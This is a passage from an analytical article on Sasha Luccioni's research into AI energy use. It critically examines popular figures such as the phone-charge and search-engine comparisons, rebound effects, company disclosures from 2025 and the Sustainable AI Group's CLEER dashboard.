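The best-known comparison from the preprint is that generating an image can take as much energy as charging a phone. The least efficient image generator tested, Stable Diffusion XL, used 11.49 watt-hours per image, nearly as much as the 12 watt-hours for a phone charge, a figure the team took from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Gizmodo ran the headline *Generating AI Images Uses as Much Energy as Charging Your Phone* and named Midjourney and DALL-E, neither of which the team had tested.

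In January 2024 the EPA nearly doubled its estimate of the emissions from charging a phone, according to the revision history of its *Greenhouse Gas Equivalencies Calculator*. The published version of the study accordingly uses 22 watt-hours per charge, which cuts the comparison to about half a charge per image. The EPA has since lowered its estimate to 19 watt-hours, which would make the comparison 0.6 of a charge.

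The figure of half a charge applies only to Stable Diffusion XL, which used the most energy of the eight image generators. The eight averaged 2.9 watt-hours per image, or 13% of a 22-watt-hour charge, while the other seven averaged about 1.7. The median for all eight was 1.35 watt-hours, about 6% of a charge. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a later model in the same family, needed about 0.6 watt-hours per image, or about 3% of a charge, in a May 2025 measurement by MIT Technology Review that the programmer Simon Willison summarised on his blog.

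Some later coverage used the corrected number. Scientific American's *AI Needs to Be More Energy-Efficient* gives "as much as 50 percent" of a charge, which is accurate if read as an upper limit. But in September 2024, The Star's *AI is ‘accelerating the climate crisis’, expert warns*, a story from the news agency AFP, still equated generating a high-definition image with a full charge.

### Thirty times a search engine

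The same AFP story reports Luccioni's warning that generative AI uses 30 times more energy than a traditional search engine. AFP spoke to her at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal, where she said she found it "particularly disappointing" that people use generative AI to search the internet, according to NDTV's version of the story. The figure of 30 comes from the reporter's paraphrase, so she may have put it more carefully.

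Luccioni said on Tech Won't Save Us that her study had found generative models using about 30 times more energy for question answering than extractive models, which copy their answers from a text they are given. This matches the SciQ result of 10 grams against 0.3. Other outlets attached nearly the same number to different comparisons. According to ZME Science, the researchers told MIT Technology Review that a generative model used 30 times more energy to classify film reviews. Xataka On's *The Electrical Grid is Suffering* gives a figure of 33 times for generative AI compared with a traditional algorithm doing a specific task.

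The study doesn't support the claim about search engines, because the team never measured one. They gave the extractive models a question and a passage of about 100 tokens in which to find the answer. A search engine first has to find the right pages among billions and rank them. That may take more energy than reading one passage, or less when spread over enormous traffic, but the experiment provides no way to determine which.

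In one comparison, Luccioni and colleagues describe extractive question answering as "akin to extractive web search" and compare the large BERT model's emissions of 0.70 grams with 2.34 and 2.36 grams for the smallest BLOOMz and Flan-T5 models. By that comparison, generative AI emits a little over three times as much, rather than 30 times. A larger generative model would raise the ratio, and so would using SciQ, where the extractive models got most of the questions wrong.

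The claim could still be roughly right for some chatbot and some search engine. Scientific American's *What Do Google’s AI Answers Cost the Environment?* quotes Luccioni saying that AI uses "orders of magnitude more energy" than traditional search, which would mean at least 100 times as much. Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog* reports that ChatGPT uses about 10 times as much energy as a standard search, and credits the International Energy Agency. Someone would have to measure the energy used by a complete web search and a complete chatbot answer to the same question to choose between 3, 10, 30 and 100.

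## 2025–2026: Company disclosure, growing demand and the Sustainable AI Group

The 2023 comparison tested models that anyone could download. Most people use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which run on servers where outsiders can't measure energy use directly. In 2025 Luccioni turned to two questions that testing one model can't answer: what companies disclose about their energy use, and whether AI's total consumption keeps rising while each answer uses less energy.

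### Whether efficiency raises total energy use

The 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption rose as industry learned to use coal more efficiently. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that AI could follow the same pattern. Cheaper computing makes new uses worthwhile, and the extra use can cancel some or all of the saving. Economists call this a rebound effect, or Jevons' paradox when total consumption rises.

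As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a service answers 1 billion requests a day at 1 watt-hour each. Energy per request then falls tenfold while requests rise twentyfold:

Before: 1 billion × 1 Wh = 1,000 MWh a day

After: 20 billion × 0.1 Wh = 2,000 MWh a day

Total energy use doubles, but efficiency didn't necessarily cause the increase. If people would have sent 20 billion requests anyway, the improvement saved 18,000 MWh a day. If they would have sent only 5 billion, some of the growth is a rebound, but the improvement still saved 3,000 MWh a day. Efficiency raised total energy use only if people would otherwise have sent fewer than 2 billion requests.

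Google search is a rough real example. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026), which Luccioni co-wrote, starts from Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 watt-hours per search, when people made about 792 billion searches a year. By 2025 they made about 5 trillion. If each of those used Gemini at 0.24 watt-hours, total energy use would be five times as high as in 2009 (the paper gives six, which is the growth in searches). But a 20% saving per search can hardly have caused a sixfold rise in searches, so most of the increase would be ordinary growth.

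The same problem affects the rebound paper's evidence on chips. Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the hardware was becoming more efficient. Demand grew faster than efficiency, but ChatGPT's popularity would have led to many GPU sales even if the chips hadn't improved. The paper's other examples have less to do with data centres. Apple, for instance, released AI features that ran only on recent iPhones, which gave people a reason to replace phones that still worked. Luccioni and colleagues also include a counterexample, Google's finding that AI navigation cut emissions by an average of 3.4%.

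Some researchers expect efficiency gains to outpace growing demand. Patterson and colleagues predicted in 2022 that the carbon footprint of training "will plateau, then shrink" as models, chips and data centres improved. Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet pointed out in 2021 that forecasters had raised the same alarm during the dot-com boom of the early 2000s. Those forecasts were wrong because they relied on poor data and missed large gains in data-centre efficiency. Luccioni and colleagues agree that efficiency gains were largely enough in the past, but argue that AI needn't follow the same course.

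A more recent forecast suggests that Koomey and Masanet's warning still applies. Brookings, a US think tank, reports that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and that their use had grown by 12% a year since 2017. It also cites an estimate that they will use nearly 1,050 terawatt-hours by 2026. At 12% a year the total would reach only about 520, so use would have to grow by almost 60% a year to match the estimate.

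To show a rebound, a researcher would need the energy per request, the price and the number of requests for the same service over several years. They would also need an estimate of what people would have done without the improvement. A price cut that reached some customers before others would help, because the researcher could compare the two groups. Ebert and colleagues concede that the effect is "difficult to prove" while developers don't publish their totals.

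The research group Epoch AI has found that the price of a given level of AI performance falls steeply from year to year. A lower price doesn't necessarily mean lower energy use, since a provider can also charge less by accepting a smaller profit margin or paying less for chips. The comparison also holds the quality of the answer fixed, while many customers spend the savings on a better model. Lower prices would trigger a rebound, but only data on how much people use AI could show that one had happened.

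### Where the popular figures came from

Few official numbers were available, so journalists and researchers relied on old or borrowed ones. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues traced three of these numbers in *Misinformation by Omission* (2025).

One claim is that training an AI model emits as much as five cars do in their lifetimes. It comes from a 2019 paper by Strubell, who also co-wrote the new one. The 2019 paper estimated emissions of 284 tonnes for neural architecture search, a process that tries out many designs for a model. Developers rarely do this, but news stories applied the figure to training in general. The same paper estimated that one ordinary training job emitted 26 pounds, or about 12 kilograms.

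Luccioni and colleagues blame the way the five-car estimate spread but don't mention that it was wrong. Patterson's team had found it to be 88 times too high, which would make the real figure about 3 tonnes. For the largest models, though, five cars is now far too low. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, 40 times the five-car estimate, so the plateau that Patterson predicted had not arrived by 2024.

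Another popular figure is 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request, ten times as much as a Google search. In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably "cost 10 times more" than a keyword search. A paper published that October combined his remark with the 0.3 watt-hours per search that Google had reported in 2009. The energy figure for ChatGPT therefore rests on a comment about cost by someone with no connection to OpenAI. Out of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated the 3 watt-hours or the tenfold comparison, and only 5 called for caution. BetaKit's *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture*, a story about the launch of Luccioni's own firm, also repeats the claim.

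The third figure is favorable to AI. Boston Consulting Group wrote in 2021 that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. It based this estimate on its experience with clients and didn't show the calculation.

The team also looked at how much use comes with no disclosure, using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Among its 20 most used models in May 2025, 84% of the tokens went through models whose developers had published nothing that would allow an estimate of environmental impact. Another 14% went through models with enough published detail for outsiders to make an estimate, and 2% through the only model whose developer had reported environmental data directly. These figures exclude use of ChatGPT's own app, so the share without disclosure was probably higher for the general public.

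### The company figures of 2025

Two large companies then published figures for the electricity used per answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned one for ChatGPT in a blog post in June 2025. In August, *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025) announced a much more detailed study of Gemini. Both figures are close to an independent estimate by Epoch AI, which calculated how much computing an answer needs and converted that into electricity.

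| Source | Energy per request | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | The method, the model and what counts as an average query |
| Google, median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Images, video, the average and the number of prompts |
| Epoch AI, typical GPT-4o query | 0.3 Wh | Other models, including those that reason at length |

All three figures are about a tenth of the one in the news stories, and less than a tenth of the 4 watt-hours per request that Luccioni's team measured for a lightly used copy of BLOOM. Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours covers more than its AI chips. Mytton reports in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that the chips used 58% of the energy, ordinary processors and memory used 24%, and spare machines and the data centre itself used the rest.

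A median doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. If 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one uses 100, the median is still 0.24, but the average is 1.24. Google's emissions figure of 0.03 grams of CO2eq per prompt is also lower than it would be based on the grid alone, because it includes credit for clean electricity the company has bought. At the US average of 385 grams per kilowatt-hour, a 0.24 watt-hour prompt would emit about 0.09 grams.

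In Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (2025), Luccioni and the data scientist Théo Alves da Costa graded AI companies on their environmental disclosures. They gave OpenAI a D, Google a B- and the French developer Mistral a B. Mistral earned its grade for a peer-reviewed study that estimated the emissions from a 400-token answer at 1.14 grams of CO2eq. That is 38 times Google's figure, but the two companies used different methods and Mistral published no energy figure, so nobody can tell how much of the gap reflects a real difference in emissions.

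Luccioni and da Costa's main complaint was that a per-request figure doesn't measure the total. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) reports that, according to Google, the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Luccioni and da Costa contrasted this with a rise of at least 51% in Google's emissions since 2019. The comparison is weak because it covers one year for Gemini but several years for the whole company. Assuming the average fell about as much as the median, Gemini's text prompts used more energy in total only if their number grew more than 33-fold, and Google didn't publish how many there were.

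The pair's arithmetic suggests that text prompts account for a small part of Google's energy use. If 400 million people each sent Gemini one prompt a day, the prompts would use 35,040 MWh a year, about 0.1% of the company's energy use in 2024. Even 20 prompts each per day would use about 2%. Luccioni is right to ask for totals, but they may show that most of the growth comes from something other than chat. OpenAI's budget also suggests this. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that research and development took 64.5% of its computing budget in 2024 and final training runs another 5.7%, which leaves at most 30% for answering users.

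### Reasoning models and the case for regulation

The figures for 2025 also contain little information about reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, then head of AI sustainability at Salesforce, had worked together on the AI Energy Score. The project runs openly available models on identical GPUs with the same test data and rates them from one to five stars, like the energy label on a fridge.

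The reasoning models that the project added in December 2025 used 30 times as much energy on average as models without reasoning. Some used 150 to 700 times as much as the same model with reasoning turned off. Ebert and colleagues later apply this range to reasoning models generally, which is inconsistent with an average of 30. The reasoning models also wrote 300 to 800 times as many tokens, so longer output probably explains nearly all the difference. The star rating measures energy use but not whether answers are correct. Someone with a hard problem would care more about the energy used per correct answer.

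Energy estimates for reasoning models on commercial services vary widely. Ebert and colleagues cite an outside estimate of 18 watt-hours for a medium-length GPT-5 answer. At 2.5 billion requests a day, that comes to 16.4 terawatt-hours a year, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours would bring the total to 0.31 terawatt-hours, enough for about 30,000 homes. The higher estimate is probably well above the true average, since many requests don't need long reasoning. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, also describes a 2026 Microsoft study which found that many public estimates are too high because they ignore companies' existing energy savings. Even so, the 53-fold gap between the two figures is a good argument for requiring companies to publish their data.

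Ebert and colleagues compared eleven jurisdictions and found that only the European Union has binding rules on disclosing the energy use of AI models. Those rules mostly cover training, and companies report the information to authorities, who must keep it confidential.

The paper proposes that companies publish the energy and water used for inference, the number of requests a day, how much energy use varies between requests, where the computing happens, and a yearly total for each product. Users would see an energy rating before signing up and could opt out of generative AI features they don't need. A rating can steer people to a more efficient model, but it can't stop them from using it more. The request counts and yearly totals would be the most useful part of the proposal, because they are the missing data needed to test for rebound, in which increased use offsets efficiency gains.

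Companies may object that this would expose trade secrets. The paper responds that energy use depends on too many hidden choices, such as model design, batching and cooling, for a rival to infer them from an energy figure. This is convincing for energy per request, but less so for the number of requests, from which rivals could learn how popular a product is.

### The Sustainable AI Group and its dashboard

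Seven months after criticising enormous data centres in her second TED talk, Luccioni joined Gamazaychikov in announcing the Sustainable AI Group, which tries to change what companies buy. BetaKit reports that the Montreal firm was already working with clients in technology, finance and media, and with Mila. The firm sells advice on AI's environmental impact, so it has a commercial interest in companies treating that impact as a problem.

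According to Latitude Media, the firm helps clients find out where they use AI and estimate and track its environmental impact. It also wants their contracts to address environmental questions, such as whether a provider runs data centres on off-grid gas. Luccioni told Goldman that customer demand may be the strongest force for change, and acknowledged that efficiency alone may not be enough while demand keeps rising. Her rebound argument implies that a client that saves money by switching to small models may run more of them, but a contract that requires cleaner electricity lowers the emissions of every request.

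Clients can't measure the energy used by the models they rely on most. The University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026) describes free software for measuring AI's electricity use, but the software can't test queries to proprietary models. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group released CLEER, a method for estimating the energy those queries use, together with a public dashboard. The team ran more than 20 open models on known hardware in over 2,400 tests, varying the chips and how the models shared them. For each closed model except Google's, it then estimated a range from the measured power of open models that perform similarly, mainly in how fast they generate text. Google runs Gemini on its own chips, whose energy use outsiders can't measure directly, so the team started from the chip energy Google had published and adjusted it for each model's observed performance, with assumptions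 about how Google runs Gemini.

The team estimated that the more capable tiers, which include Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol, use almost four times as much energy on average as lighter models like Haiku and Terra. An agentic session, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, typically used 27 times as much energy as a chat session with the same model. In about one in five comparisons, the cheaper model was estimated to use more energy, so price is only a rough guide to energy use.

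Release date had no meaningful relationship with energy use. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding on falling costs, because matching last year's quality can get much cheaper even if each new top model uses as much energy as the one before.

The match between open and closed models is the weakest step. Speed depends on a model's size, how many chips the company gives it and how many users share them. A company could make a large model fast by putting fewer users on each chip, which takes more energy per answer, and CLEER might then underestimate the model's size and energy use. Testing many arrangements widens the range of estimates to allow for this, but doesn't show which arrangement the company uses. The team also calibrated the method against the few figures companies have published, so agreement with those figures is not independent confirmation.

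Comparisons between two models from the same company are more reliable, because a wrong guess about the company's chips or cooling affects both in much the same way. The fourfold gap is more believable than any single watt-hour figure on the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*. However, the dashboard assumes that every model handles the same number of tokens, and a light model that needs five attempts would use more energy than a large one that succeeds the first time.

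The dashboard's carbon figures need more care than its energy figures. Its default settings, which users can change, are for power from an on-site gas plant at 640 grams per kilowatt-hour and an overhead of 45%. With the figures Patterson's team used for GPT-3, 429 grams and 10%, the same computing would emit about half as much. Saporiti (2026) notes in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale* that Anthropic's models came out highest and that the newest OpenAI and Google models were missing.

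Gamazaychikov said in Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) that if the companies think the estimates are wrong, they can "prove it with some actual data". Such data would be welcome, but a company's silence doesn't confirm the estimates.

### One person's use and the local cost

Critics such as the writer Andy Masley argue that one person's chatbot use is too small to matter, and the arithmetic supports them. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) puts a German household's electricity use at 3,000 to 3,500 kWh a year. Asking a chatbot 100 questions a day at 0.3 watt-hours each would use about 11 kWh a year, or a third of 1% of the household's total. AI's share of the world's electricity is also small, since the 1.5% that data centres use includes video, email and other services.

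A typical agentic session uses 27 times as much energy as a chat session, according to CLEER. If a chat session consists of five answers at 0.3 watt-hours each, an agentic session would use about 40 watt-hours. Ten of those a day would add about 148 kWh a year, or between 4 and 5% of the household's electricity.

Luccioni's reply concerns total emissions and particular places. In the piece for Hugging Face, she and da Costa point out that carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so warming depends on total emissions, however little each request contributes. That is a good reason for companies to report totals, but it applies equally to every other source of carbon dioxide and doesn't show that AI should take priority.

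Her point about particular places is stronger, because a global average hides how concentrated data centres are. Luccioni and colleagues cite Loudoun County in Virginia, whose data centres use a quarter of the state's energy by their figure. She told Goldman that cooling also involves a local trade-off, because evaporative systems consume a lot of water, while closed loops that reuse it need more electricity.

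Luccioni and colleagues note that Ireland and the Netherlands halted new data centres in certain regions because of the strain on their grids. In May 2026 Luccioni told Goldman that criticism of AI data centres had become bipartisan, both on social media and in government. Local limits can't do much to reduce AI's total environmental impact, though, because a company refused in one region can build in another, perhaps on a dirtier grid.
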